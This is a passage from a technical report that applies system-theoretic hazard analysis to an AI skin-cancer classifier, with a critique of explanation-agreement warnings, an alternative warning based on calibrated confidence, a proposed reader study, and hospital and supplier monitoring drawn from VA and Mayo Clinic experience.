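| G1: clear explanations | 7, 8, 9 | Structured panels, simplified images, a summary written by a language model | Feedback |
| G2: visible status and reliability | 2, 3, 4 | Status indicators, confidence score | Feedback |
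| G3: explanations on request | 5, 6 | Buttons and queries for more detail, adaptive prompts | Feedback |
| G4: calibrated trust | 10, 11, 12 | Reflection prompts, reminders to verify, cues for shared decisions | Instruction |
| G5: consistent explanations | 8 | Agreement score | Feedback |
| G6: low mental load | 6, 10 | Clean layout, details that open on demand, patient data on the same screen | Feedback |

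The confidence score is the classifier's estimate of how likely its diagnosis is to be correct. The agreement score indicates how far different methods of explaining that diagnosis point to the same parts of the image or the same features. If agreement is low, the software can display a warning, ask the clinician to reflect, or generate text about the disagreement. A wrong "benign" diagnosis would trigger none of these responses if all the explanation methods agreed. Hagiwara and colleagues warn that consistent explanations can share the same error.

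Every feature in the table informs or reminds the clinician, and none prevents an action. This is partly because the study's boundary excludes the patient and the treatment, so the screen has no discharge button to block. But even within that boundary, the design could have hidden the result until the clinician had recorded a reading, which would have given G4 a feature that doesn't depend on her paying attention to a reminder.

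The table is still valuable because a reviewer can use it to trace each listed feature to the unsafe action it is supposed to prevent. The reviewer should also check that every feature on the screen appears in the analysis. The prototype's suggested next steps, also written by a language model, are missing from the study's table of UCAs, guidelines and features. They are probably the most influential thing on the screen, because they tell the clinician what to do.

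### When constraints conflict

Suppose the clinic adds a prompt after every "benign" label that reads, "Have you considered that this may be wrong?" Nearly all of these prompts would follow a correct label, and Leveson warns that people become insensitive to signals they see too often. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes an earlier study in which asking people why an AI suggestion might be wrong reduced over-reliance, but people often found the most effective interventions frustrating or cumbersome. It also warns that too much friction can increase mental load and reduce trust.

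The same prompt after a "melanoma" label could do harm, because it would encourage the dermatologist to look for reasons to reject a correct warning. By the earlier rough calculation, rejected warnings are also the larger source of missed cancers.

Where the clinic puts an extra step matters as much as what the step requires. *SimClinician* (2025) simulated clinicians working with a diagnostic AI and found that even one additional click to override it made agreement the easier option. This result shows what the simulation's assumptions about behaviour imply, not what real clinicians do. If real clinicians behave the same way, a confirmation box that appears whenever the dermatologist disagrees with the classifier would push her towards discharge after a wrong "benign" label. Leveson's general rule is that hazardous states should be hard to enter and safe ones easy. A discharge should therefore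 need a second review if either the dermatologist's reading or the label points to melanoma, and a biopsy should never need an extra click.

This rule counters both over-reliance and aversion without telling anyone how much to trust the software. With it, the clinic could probably do without the prompts. The rule has two likely side effects. Dermatologists may order more biopsies of harmless moles because that is now the quicker choice, and they may record fewer lesions as "suspicious" to avoid calling a colleague. The clinic can watch for both by comparing its biopsy rate and its share of "suspicious" readings before and after the change.

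Hiding the result also takes time. In the lung nodule meta-analysis, second reading added an average of 78 seconds per case, though this estimate is uncertain. At that rate, an afternoon with 30 lesions would run 39 minutes longer, which could delay patients with melanomas who are waiting for appointments (H-B). Plinz-Saßmannshausen, Ontika and colleagues (2025), in *Designing a human-centered AI solution with radiologists to improve prostate cancer diagnosis*, cite interviews with German physicians who tended to double-check AI recommendations. One complained that the thorough reviews cancelled out the time the software was meant to save.

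Careful wording can remove some of this conflict. The mammography robot originally had to respond to a radiographer's command within one second, which could have clashed with the new safety checks. Stefanakos and colleagues kept the limit but measured it from the completion of the checks. The clinic could do the same by running the classifier in the background during the examination and requiring the result to appear within a second of the dermatologist recording her reading. She would then lose only the time needed to tap "suspicious" or "not suspicious", plus any time she spends looking, which the clinic wants her to do. If the delay is still too long, the team has to weigh H-A against H-B openly and record its reasons.

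### Analysing the summary as a new part of the system

A safety measure can create new hazards. The designers of the tile robot considered adding stabiliser legs to stop it tipping over. With legs, the robot could extend its arm before the legs were out, or drive off with them still extended and damage nearby equipment. Each possibility needed a new constraint, and the legs needed their own controller.

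The language-model summary in the dermoscopy prototype needs the same treatment. It condenses the output of several explanation methods into a short text, which adds a feedback path between the classifier and the clinician. Hagiwara and colleagues note that clinicians may rely on the summary without checking the underlying explanations. Another of their features (G6) makes this more likely because it hides details until someone opens them, leaving the summary as the easiest thing to read. *Liability and Standard of Care in AI-Driven Psychiatric Practice* warns that a clinician with such a summary may "outsource doubt to the machine". The concern is plausible, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that directly tested whether fluent text makes automation bias more likely.

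The suggested next steps are more than feedback. If the clinic expects staff to follow them or justify departing from them, the language model belongs in the control structure as a controller. The team can then repeat step 3 for both kinds of text.

| Type | Unsafe control action | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | The summary does not mention that two explanations conflict when the classifier has labelled a melanoma "benign" [H-A] | The screen must always show a conflict between explanations |
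| Provided | The summary describes the border as regular when the lesion is a melanoma with an irregular border [H-A] | The summary must not describe features that the explanation methods did not report |
| Provided | The model suggests discharge when the lesion is a melanoma [H-A] | The model must not suggest discharge |
| Too early | The summary of a wrong "benign" appears before the dermatologist has recorded her reading, when the lesion is a melanoma [H-A] | The lock must cover the summary and the suggestions as well as the label |
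| Too long | The summary of a blurred photograph stays on the screen when the nurse has retaken it and the new label is a correct "melanoma" [H-A] | The software must delete the summary when the photograph changes |

The "too early" row reveals a gap in requirement A, which requires the software to hide the label, score and heat map, but not text. A programmer could meet this requirement and still show a paragraph beginning "This lesion appears benign". The requirement needs to cover everything the software derives from the photograph.

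The timing constraints are easy to enforce in ordinary code. The content constraints are harder, because instructing a language model not to omit a conflict doesn't guarantee that it will comply. The clinic could ask the supplier to generate these statements in ordinary code instead. If the explanations conflict, the software can insert a fixed sentence at the top of the summary, such as "The two explanation methods highlight different areas", and open both images beside it. For a classifier with two labels, fixed sentences could probably replace the whole summary, which would remove the risk of invented findings.

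If the supplier keeps the generated text, the clinic should test it by planting its own errors. It could give dermatologists summaries that leave out a conflict and count how many dermatologists open the explanations before deciding. If few do, they are relying on the summary instead of the evidence it was supposed to explain, and the clinic should remove the summary.

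## Testing a safeguard: agreement between explanations

The dermoscopy study by Hagiwara and colleagues tested only one of its safeguards with data. Under this safeguard (guideline G5), the software explains each diagnosis by several methods and warns the clinician when the explanations conflict. The software can calculate agreement without being given the correct diagnosis, so if disagreement were more common among wrong diagnoses, the warnings would help the dermatologist identify which results to doubt.

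### Four methods and two measures

Two of the methods colour the photograph. Grad-CAM finds which patterns in a late layer of the network raise the score for a diagnosis and shows where in the photograph they occur. Integrated gradients turns a reference picture, such as an all-black one, into the real photograph step by step and adds up how much each pixel's change alters the score.

The other two methods rate concepts that a dermatologist would recognise. TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) uses example pictures to locate a concept such as "irregular border" inside the network, then measures whether strengthening that concept would raise the network's score. SHAP divides the score among the inputs according to how much each one adds, on average, when combined with different sets of the others. Hagiwara and colleagues apply SHAP to the same concepts as TCAV so they can compare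 the two.

To compare heat maps, they keep only the pixels above a fixed threshold, which leaves one highlighted region per map. They then calculate the intersection over union (IoU) of regions A and B:

IoU = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Intersection over union is the area that both maps highlight divided by the area that at least one highlights. It is 0 if the regions don't overlap and 1 if they are identical. Two regions of equal size that share half their area score only 0.33.

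For the concepts, each method gives a list of scores, u and v, and the measure is cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

It is 1 if the two lists have the same proportions, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

### What the 40 images show

Hagiwara and colleagues used 40 test images from PH2, a public set of dermoscopy pictures of moles and melanomas. Their classifier was AlexNet, a network from 2012. On both measures, they call agreement low at 0.4 or less and high at 0.5 or more.

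| Methods compared | Measure | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM and integrated gradients | IoU | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| TCAV and SHAP | Cosine similarity | 0.70 | 0.15 |

They don't report how often the overlap between heat maps was low enough to trigger a warning. The following calculation is not theirs, but it needs only their mean and variance. Cantelli's inequality limits the share of values that can lie a distance k or more above the mean, whatever the shape of the distribution:

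share ≤ variance / (variance + k²)

The distance from 0.13 to 0.4 is 0.27, so at most 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.0729), or 12%, of the images can reach 0.4. At least 88% must score below that. The published variance may be rounded, so the table also gives the result for the largest variance that rounds to 0.01.

| | Variance 0.010 | Variance just under 0.015 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of images with low overlap | At least 88% | At least 83% |
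| Number with low overlap | At least 36 of 40 | At least 34 of 40 |
| Number with high overlap | At most 2 of 40 | At most 3 of 40 |

A warning based on overlap would therefore appear on nearly every case. The dermatologist could infer almost nothing from it about the lesion in front of her, and she would soon learn to click past it.

The study's showcase example has the same problem. The software labels an atypical but harmless mole "melanoma" with high confidence, and the clinician looks again because the consistency score is "relatively low" at 0.363. If that score is the IoU, it is about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, so the example of disagreement would be one of the cases in which the heat maps agreed best.

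Concept scores might work better as a trigger. Given their mean and variance, anywhere from 1 to about 17 of the 40 images could have low scores, so a warning based on them could single out some cases. But cosine similarity doesn't reliably compare the rankings of concepts, although Hagiwara and colleagues describe it as doing so. If TCAV scores border, colour and texture 3, 2 and 1, and SHAP scores them 1, 2 and 3, the rankings are exactly reversed. The similarity is still 10/14, or 0.71, which counts as high agreement and is slightly above the study's average.

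### Why explanations of a correct diagnosis can conflict

The low overlap may be due more to the shapes of the maps than to the diagnoses. Grad-CAM maps are coarse. The network in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) divides a 320-pixel-wide image into a 10 by 10 grid, with each cell covering about a thousand pixels. Integrated gradients scores individual pixels and tends to pick out scattered fine detail, as *An explainable dual-branch transformer–ConvNeXt framework for robust lung histopathology classification* reports for images of lung tissue.

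This difference in shape limits how high the IoU can be. If Grad-CAM highlights 2,000 pixels around the edge of a mole and integrated gradients highlights 300 pixels, all inside that region, the IoU is 300/2,000, or 0.15. The software would warn a dermatologist that the maps conflict, even though she would say they agree.

The threshold also affects how much explanations overlap. Bitew, Almaw and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Deep Learning for Malaria Parasite Detection and Species Differentiation*, kept the top quarter of pixels in every map, so all the regions were the same size. The regions from three methods overlapped with a mean IoU of 0.58. The images were tight crops around single parasites, which also raises overlap, so the two averages are not directly comparable.

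Even with perfect measures, the methods would often differ because they calculate different things. Integrated gradients compares the photograph with a reference picture, whereas Grad-CAM uses no reference. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) trace many conflicts to such design choices and argue that it usually makes no sense to ask which explanation is correct. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

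A heat map can also be unstable. *CAMEO* (2026) added invisible noise to 3,000 skin images, and the Grad-CAM map changed enough to count as unstable in 24.8% of them. For those patients, a second photograph taken a moment later might switch the warning on or off.

Conflicts between explanations may also be common. *Trusting Right Predictions for Wrong Reasons* (2026) applied the same explanation method to three lung cancer models. Agreement between their predictions was above 0.99, but their explanations shared less than 0.26 of the signal. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) argues that stability depends on the particular combination of network and explanation method. A supplier would therefore have to set the warning limits again for every new version of the classifier.

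### Whether disagreement predicts a wrong diagnosis

Hagiwara and colleagues compared the explanations with one another but not with the correct diagnoses, so their experiment can't show whether AlexNet was wrong more often when its explanations conflicted. They inspected low-agreement cases by eye and found that many had ambiguous or complex patterns. But on the heat-map measure almost every image was a low-agreement case, so there were few others to compare them with. They also didn't test the warning with clinicians.

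They acknowledge most of this, warning that consistent explanations can share an error, that a conflict doesn't mean the diagnosis is wrong, and that showing an agreement score next to a confidence score may add to the clinician's mental load. They regard agreement as a complementary signal and plan user studies. These caveats are hard to reconcile with their conclusion that disagreement is "a meaningful indicator of potential safety risks".

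The malaria study provides the best support for the idea. Bitew and colleagues used a classifier to identify the species of malaria parasite in 2,847 small image crops from blood smears, and counted how many of the three explanation methods supported each answer. Accuracy rose from 73.8% when no method supported the answer to 89.5% when all three did. Some of the crops came from images they had trained the classifier on, but on 60 held-out images accuracy still rose by about five percentage points for each additional method.

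They also found that using the count alongside the classifier's own confidence raised the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) from 0.812 to 0.836, a small but statistically significant gain. The AUROC here is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one.

However, a method counted as supporting an answer if its map overlapped sufficiently with a box that a person had drawn round the parasite. A clinic would have no such box unless someone had already examined the specimen. The result shows that answers are more often right when the maps overlap with the parasite, but it doesn't show that they are more often right when the maps agree with each other.

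Chapagai and colleagues ran a much larger test on chest X-rays, with 303,768 decisions for each of two networks and data from the United States and Vietnam. They measured how strongly each heat map concentrated on the chest, which software can calculate without human annotation. Adding this measure to the network's confidence didn't help detect errors, and they could rule out a gain of more than 0.011 in AUROC for a detector set up at the original hospital. For one network, decisions with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong at the original hospital but more often right in Hanoi, so a check tuned at the first site made error detection worse at the second.

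This is strong evidence against trusting a heat map just because it looks sensible, but it isn't a direct test of agreement. Chapagai and colleagues note that their explanation methods disagreed a lot and that disagreement might behave differently as a warning. None of these studies tested the signal that the dermoscopy prototype would use.

### Warnings with better evidence

An alternative is to warn the dermatologist when the classifier itself is uncertain. The warning is useful only if the classifier's confidence is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the labels it gives with 90% confidence are right. The raw score of 91% in the accident had not been calibrated.

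Khan and Ahmad (2026), in *Causal Uncertainty-Decomposed Ensemble Learning for Confounding-Aware Skin Cancer Detection in Dermoscopic Images*, checked an uncertainty score against actual errors in a collection of 25,331 images. When the software passed the most uncertain 10% of cases to a human, its accuracy on the rest rose from 89.7% to 93.2%, and it missed a smaller share of melanomas. These accuracies are averages across diagnoses, but treating them as ordinary accuracies gives a rough estimate that the deferred cases contained about 40% of all the errors. A warning on one case in ten that catches roughly that share of errors is far more useful than one that appears on nine in ten. Khan and Ahmad tested only on images from the same collection, and say that the method still needs testing at other centres.

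Researchers ran a larger test in mammography, simulating a reading strategy on 41,469 past examinations from Utrecht. In this strategy, described in The ASCO Post's *Hybrid AI approach with uncertainty quantification for mammography reading*, software decides alone when its uncertainty is low, and two radiologists read the examination otherwise. According to *AI guided hybrid reading maintains mammography accuracy*, radiologists would still have had to read 61.9% of the examinations, and the strategy would have found about as many cancers as two radiologists reading all of them.

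Conformal prediction offers a different kind of warning. It uses cases with known diagnoses to build a set of labels for each new case, so that the set contains the true label with a chosen probability. The dermatologist's classifier could then return "melanoma", "benign" or both, and returning both would serve as the "don't know" output it lacks. In cancer classification, *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026) found that the set contained the correct label in 79.7% of the cases where the model's first choice was wrong.

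The guarantee is an average over all patients, so it may not hold for patients with cancer. Among a thousand referrals with 60 cancers, a 95% guarantee still holds if 50 prediction sets omit the true label, and all 50 could belong to patients with cancer. The supplier would have to set a separate guarantee for melanomas, which requires many confirmed cases. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that the theory may encourage clinicians to rely on too few calibration cases.

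Confidence was the most reliable sign of error in the chest X-ray study, but even its AUROC for flagged findings was only 0.61 to 0.69. Settings chosen at one hospital also failed at another, where one network's sensitivity for fluid in the lungs fell from 42.4% to 0.8%, although it could still rank patients by risk reasonably well. A clinic would need to calibrate any of these warnings on its own patients.

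It is also unclear how clinicians would respond. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed outlines that software had drawn on spinal scans. When they could see the software's uncertainty estimates, they trusted the outlines more (3.8 against 3.2 on a five-point scale) and spent about 39 seconds on each review instead of 45. The faster reviews are an improvement only if the physicians saved the time on sound outlines rather than faulty ones.

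### The study that would settle it

The first stage needs no clinicians. The team would run the classifier on images of lesions with confirmed diagnoses from at least two hospitals that supplied none of its training images. Using cases from one hospital, the team would fit two error detectors, one that uses only the classifier's calibrated confidence and one that also uses agreement between explanations. The team would then compare the detectors on cases from a different hospital. The main result should be the share of wrong "benign" labels that each detector catches when it can flag at most 10% of cases.

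The main obstacle is getting enough images. A classifier with a sensitivity of 98% must process 5,000 melanomas to produce 100 wrong "benign" labels, so the team would probably have to pool several archives. If agreement adds no information beyond the classifier's confidence at this stage, the supplier can drop it and save the cost of a reader study.

If it does add something, the second stage tests what dermatologists do with it. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* is a useful model. In that study, 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 dermoscopic images, and detailed explanations raised their accuracy by 2.8 percentage points over AI without explanations. Eye tracking showed that they looked more closely at a lesion when they disagreed with the software. It could also show whether dermatologists look at the lesion again after a warning or look only at the button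 that closes the warning.

The team would randomly assign dermatologists to four groups. Each dermatologist would record their own reading, then see the label, score and heat map, and then choose biopsy, follow-up or discharge.

| Warnings | What the group is for |
|---|---|
| None | Shows how often dermatologists follow wrong labels without a warning |
| On randomly chosen images | Shows the effect of an interruption that carries no information |
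| When explanations disagree | Shows whether agreement helps more than a random interruption |
| When calibrated confidence is low | Shows whether a simpler signal does as well or better |

The three groups with warnings should receive the same number. Without the random group, a benefit from making people pause could look like a benefit from the agreement score. The wrong labels must be the classifier's own mistakes, because a label altered by researchers would no longer match its explanations.

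The main outcome is how often a dermatologist who first found a melanoma suspicious discharges the patient after seeing the AI wrongly label it "benign". The team should separately analyse wrong labels that come without a warning, since she may take the absence of a warning as reassurance. It should also count how often she rejects a correct "melanoma" label, because the warning in the published showcase casts doubt on that label. The number of biopsies of harmless moles and the time per case measure the safeguard's drawbacks.

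If 35% of such readings end in a discharge, as in the CORA experiment, the team would need about 325 readings per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 25%. At five readings per dermatologist, they would need 65 people per group and 260 in all. The actual number would be higher because decisions by the same person tend to be similar. A study of this size is feasible. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* recruited more than 200 dermatologists for a web-based experiment with 24 cases each. In that experiment, correct advice raised accuracy by 3% and incorrect advice lowered it by 7%, so the team should also plan for effects smaller than ten points.

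The supplier should show the agreement warning only if it prevents more wrong discharges than random warnings do, without making dermatologists reject correct "melanoma" labels more often. If a warning based on low confidence works equally well, the supplier should use that instead, because it needs no second explanation method and gives the dermatologist one fewer number to interpret.

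## Adding the hospital and the software supplier to the analysis

The clinic's safeguards, such as the second review before some discharges, depend on people above the dermatologist to maintain them. A manager may waive the review during a staff shortage, a supplier's update may remove the lock on the result, or a technician may connect a camera whose colours cause the classifier to make errors. To find such dangers, the team also treats these people as controllers, with their own feedback and unsafe control actions (UCAs).

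### Extending the diagram upward

Kim (2025), in *Hazard Analysis of Health Information Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)*, builds a control structure for hospital software one level at a time. It starts with the electronic patient record, then adds the clinicians and IT staff, and finally the hospital's managers, the software vendor, insurers, standards bodies and regulators. Each new box comes with the instructions it sends and the information it gets back. The clinic can do the same:

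| Controller | Control actions | Feedback it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Approves the product, restricts it or withdraws it | Reports of harm, results of the supplier's monitoring |
| Supplier | Retrains the classifier, changes its threshold, releases new versions | Pathology results for lesions the classifier labelled |
| Hospital management | Provides staff and money, signs the contract | Audit results, requests for staff |
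| Head of dermatology | Sets the reading rules, the length of appointments and the training | Disagreements between dermatologists and classifier, cancers found after discharge |
| IT team | Connects cameras, installs updates, switches the classifier off | Failed runs, camera models, software versions |

The supplier is the hardest to place in the control structure. It controls the classifier but has no authority over the dermatologist, and the hospital can control the supplier only through the contract. If the hospital wants advance notice of updates, or the right to postpone one, it has to negotiate this before signing. The supplier also depends on the hospital for feedback, since it can't learn which melanomas its product missed unless somebody sends it the pathology reports.

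### Alerts at the Department of Veterans Affairs

In September 2025, Thomas and colleagues published an STPA of the clinical decision support software at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a health service for former members of the armed forces. The software warns clinicians about problems such as dangerous drug combinations. Its alerts come from rules that people write, not from a model trained on data, so the analysis is not direct evidence about AI classifiers. However, it examines in unusual detail how an organisation maintains its software.

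Thomas and colleagues list six losses: death or serious injury of a patient, burnout among clinicians, damage to reputation, fewer patients treated, less ability to work with other institutions, and unaffordable costs. They name three main hazards:

| Hazard | Losses it leads to |
|---|---|
| H-1: a patient receives less than the acceptable standard of care | Injury, reputation |
| H-2: the software is not usable in clinical practice | Burnout, fewer patients treated, cost |
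| H-3: unauthorised people access and use patient data | Reputation, work with other institutions |

By the handbook's criteria, "less than the acceptable standard" is nearly as circular as "unsafe". The tracing of hazards to losses also has a gap, because H-2 isn't linked to patient injury even though both of its sub-hazards are (data that staff can't reach in time and data that they misread). Someone who ranked the main hazards by their losses would wrongly conclude that unusable software affects only morale and money.

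The analysis covers four controllers. Clinical councils, made up of clinicians from one specialty, request new rules. The health IT team decides whether a rule is feasible, then writes, deploys and repairs it. The decision support software generates alerts and can block an order. Clinicians order tests and treatments, and enter the data the rules depend on. The vendor, managers and regulators appear in the diagram, but Thomas and colleagues did not analyse their actions.

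Three of the UCAs show how a rule can stop protecting patients without anyone intending it:

| Unsafe control action | Scenario |
|---|---|
| The health IT team does not fix a rule when the rule is broken | Nobody has submitted a ticket, so the team doesn't know |
| The health IT team does not install a vendor's rule when a newer version is available | The team knows about the new version, but it requires other software packages and the team can't adapt it to local sites |
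| A clinical council does not request a new rule when the current one no longer meets clinical guidelines | The council doesn't track which rules came from which guidelines, and this may not be among its duties |

Kim describes a similar case, in which the record system's internal code for a drug changes and the IT team doesn't update the rule that uses it. The alert no longer appears, and the team may take its absence as a sign that the rule is working.

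### What the analysis found

The VA has about 4,000 rules and three or four people to manage them. To check every rule once a year, each person would have to check about five every working day, on top of repairing broken rules and writing new ones. About a third of the rules come from the vendor, and the VA is several versions behind on some of them because the vendor doesn't reliably announce updates.

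The software records how often clinicians override each alert, but nobody has the job of studying these figures. The overall override rate of about 90% overstates how often clinicians reject alerts, because the software also counts an override when a clinician closes an informational alert whose only button is "OK". If half of all alerts were of this kind, clinicians would have overridden 80% of the others (40 of every 50). If four-fifths were, they would have overridden 50% of the others. The VA can't use the override rate as a warning sign until it separates the two kinds of alert.

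Detailed logs are available for only 30 days, so the IT team struggles to diagnose faults in rules it deployed earlier. The team also gets no feedback from the VA's investigations of incidents, even when a rule directly contributed to the harm. When the VA approves a rule, it carefully documents the reason, which many organisations fail to do, but it doesn't link this document to the rule in use.

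Above all, the rules have no clinical owner. Nobody is responsible for checking whether a rule still matches the guidelines, how often it gives false alerts or whether it has side effects. A few specialties, such as pharmacy, look after their own rules informally. Many other groups wrongly assume that the IT team owns all the rules.

Technical maintenance isn't enough. For example, one rule updates the weight used to calculate a patient's drug doses whenever someone records a new measurement. Ward staff value this because doctors often forget to enter the weight themselves. But oncologists want the weight to stay fixed during chemotherapy, and a new weight recorded at a routine visit to another doctor can make their treatment plans inaccurate. The rule works as written in both settings, so an IT team looking for faults would find none.

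### Recommendations and limits

Thomas and colleagues make five recommendations:

- give the rules a formal owner, in a role that survives reorganisations and staff turnover
- look for problems before they reach patients, through hazard analysis, human factors analysis and automatic tracking of guideline changes
- set up a clear process for the vendor to announce changes to its rules
- employ enough people to monitor existing rules as well as respond to tickets
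- require incident investigators to ask whether a rule contributed to the harm or could have prevented it

These requirements follow from the findings, but most can't yet be tested the way the clinic's can. For example, "enough people" should be defined by a number, or at least by a task those people must be able to complete, such as reviewing every high-risk rule once a year.

Thomas and colleagues say that their lists of UCAs and scenarios are not exhaustive. They chose a narrow boundary for lack of time, and this affects two of the recommendations. Managers decide how many people maintain the rules, and the vendor decides whether to announce an update, but the analysis contains no UCAs for either. In its scenarios for the outdated vendor rules, the IT team knows about the new version, although the report itself gives poor communication from the vendor as the main cause. A team that filled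 in all four classes of scenario for this UCA would have noticed the omission.

The findings also rely heavily on expert interviews and don't show how many patients were harmed. They are good evidence that these gaps existed at the VA, but weaker evidence of how much each gap matters.

### From written rules to a learned classifier

The findings about ownership and feedback also apply to the clinic, because they concern people and information rather than the type of software. The clinic's task is easier in one respect, because it has one classifier instead of 4,000 rules. But an engineer can see what is wrong with a broken rule by reading it, whereas a classifier that has become less accurate still returns a label, a score and a heat map within two seconds, and nothing in its code shows the change.

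The VA's later experience with generative AI suggests that an organisation can repeat the same mistakes with new technology. Its Office of Inspector General (OIG), an internal watchdog, examined the general-purpose chat tools that VA clinicians use in care and documentation. In a January memorandum, VA OIG (2026) reported that the health service had no formal mechanism to identify, track or resolve the risks of these tools. The officials who introduced them had not coordinated with the VA's own National Center for Patient Safety. The full report, *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), followed in June. VA OIG recommended, among other things, that the VA include AI risks in its existing patient safety programmes, and the VA agreed.

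Patients and their families are often the first to notice harm, but they can't fill the gap because they seldom know that AI was involved, as Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026) point out in *AI Safety in Health Systems*. A patient might report a missed melanoma without mentioning the classifier, and the hospital would record it as the dermatologist's error. Joyce and colleagues suggest adding a flag for AI to the ordinary incident form so that someone who understands the software reviews the report.

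### How hospitals monitor AI now

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of US hospitals about software that predicts risks or classifies patients. In 2024, 79% of the hospitals that used such software evaluated or monitored at least some of their models after installation, but only 58% did so for all or most of them. Another 18% didn't know whether they did. The survey went to whoever knew most about the hospital's IT, usually the chief information officer, so in those hospitals the person best placed to notice a lack of monitoring apparently didn't know whether there was any. Only about half of the hospitals responded, and the others may well monitor their models less.

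In the same survey, 74% of hospitals said that more than one group was accountable for evaluating the software. Chang and colleagues compare this to banking, where operational staff, risk managers and auditors each provide a line of defence. This arrangement works if each group has a defined task. At the VA, each of the several groups involved could assume that another was responsible. Joyce and colleagues advise naming two owners for every tool, including those made by outside suppliers. One owner should know the clinical work and the other the technology.

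The survey doesn't show how good the monitoring is. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* (Chow, Lee and Wu, 2025) reports on interviews with 16 radiologists in the United States and Europe. The most common method was to compare the AI's results with the radiologists' reports by hand, after the fact. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) likewise finds that most organisations rely on manual audits and periodic reviews. Suppliers don't necessarily make up for this. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

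*State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how a well-staffed team at the Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group, monitors 17 radiology algorithms. The Mayo Clinic developed the algorithms itself, and they run more than 10,000 times a week. The team receives a weekly count of runs for each algorithm, and two of these counts fell to zero. In one case, staff had changed the description attached to a type of brain scan, so the images no longer reached the algorithm. In the other, a change to the IT systems had cut off an algorithm that outlines the prostate, and the hospital retired that algorithm because a substitute was already in use.

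A third problem, repeated failures of an algorithm that outlines arteries in the head and neck, took longer to explain because each failure looked like a separate fault. When the team examined a year of failures together, most came from new CT scanners whose images were larger and had thinner slices than the algorithm could process. Without the algorithm's output, specialists needed a median of 44 minutes per case instead of 19.

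These problems were the easy ones to detect, because an algorithm that doesn't run leaves a trace. Cook and colleagues note that when an algorithm runs normally but gives a poor result, a person has to notice. The dermatologist's classifier would probably accept photographs from a new camera without an error message and mislabel some of them.

### Three unsafe actions above the dermatologist

*Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework in use at Stanford Health Care. Each monitoring plan specifies what to measure, when to review it, who must act if it changes, and what they must do. The clinic can attach the same information to its UCAs. All three UCAs below lead to hazard H-A, in which a patient with a melanoma leaves care without a biopsy or planned follow-up.

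| Unsafe control action | Indicator | Threshold | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The IT team connects a new camera when the classifier labels melanomas "benign" in its photographs | The camera model recorded in each image file | One photograph from a model that is not on the approved list | The classifier's technology owner in the IT team |
| The supplier releases a new version when it labels melanomas "benign" that the old version caught | Labels from both versions on stored photographs of melanomas confirmed by pathology | One melanoma that changes from "melanoma" to "benign" | The supplier's safety manager, named in the contract |
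| The head of dermatology does not order second reviews when dermatologists are accepting wrong "benign" labels without checking them | Discharges in a quarterly test with stored photographs of obvious melanomas, each labelled "benign" | Two discharges in 40 readings | The head of dermatology |

The first indicator resembles an alert the Mayo team already uses to flag images from an unfamiliar scanner model. In the clinic, the software should withhold its result for a photograph from an unfamiliar camera model until the IT team has compared the old and new cameras on the same lesions. The camera may also change without a new model name, for instance through a software update, so the team should record the camera's software version too.

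Crossing the second threshold triggers a review of the update, not an automatic rejection. A new version that misses one melanoma the old version caught, but catches ten the old version missed, may be worth having. The head of dermatology should make that decision using the supplier's figures. The decision needs a deadline, because the VA's outdated rules show that postponing updates is also dangerous. *High Time for Pathology AI*, a 2026 review, adds that each update should have a documented version, a named person who approved it and a way to return to the previous version.

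For the third UCA, the rate at which dermatologists disagree with the classifier is an ambiguous indicator, because a low rate can mean either that they have stopped checking or that the classifier is usually right. A test with known answers avoids this ambiguity. If careful dermatologists would discharge 1% of these obvious melanomas, a test of 40 readings would produce a false alarm about 6% of the time. If the rate had risen to 10%, the test would detect the increase about 92% of the time. Dermatologists may be more careful when they know they are being tested, so signals from daily work could supplement the test. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists some, including clusters of overrides and the time clinicians spend on the AI's output. If a dermatologist's typical reading time falls from twenty seconds to three, the head of dermatology should find out why.

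### Noticing a fall in accuracy

Accuracy can also fall without any change to the camera or software, for example when the clinic begins to see different patients. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a study in which 91% of 128 combinations of model and dataset became less accurate over time, but cautions that this is not an estimate for medical products.

The easiest indicator to collect is the number of melanomas that the classifier labelled "benign" and a pathologist later confirmed. It depends on dermatologists taking a biopsy against the software's advice. In the CORA experiment, physicians kept a correct answer in 31 of the 92 decisions in which the AI was wrong. If the classifier's sensitivity fell to 90%, it would miss six cancers per thousand referrals, and at the CORA rate the clinic would find out about only two of them. If the dermatologists stopped checking, the count would drop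 to zero and the classifier would appear perfect. The clinic therefore can't interpret this number without the quarterly test.

A better method is to have someone read the cases again. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* proposes that radiologists also report on a random sample of the X-rays that AI has called normal. In the clinic, a second dermatologist could read photographs labelled "benign" without seeing the label. The following estimate assumes that 500 of 1,000 referrals get this label and that the second reader recognises every cancer, so real audits would do worse.

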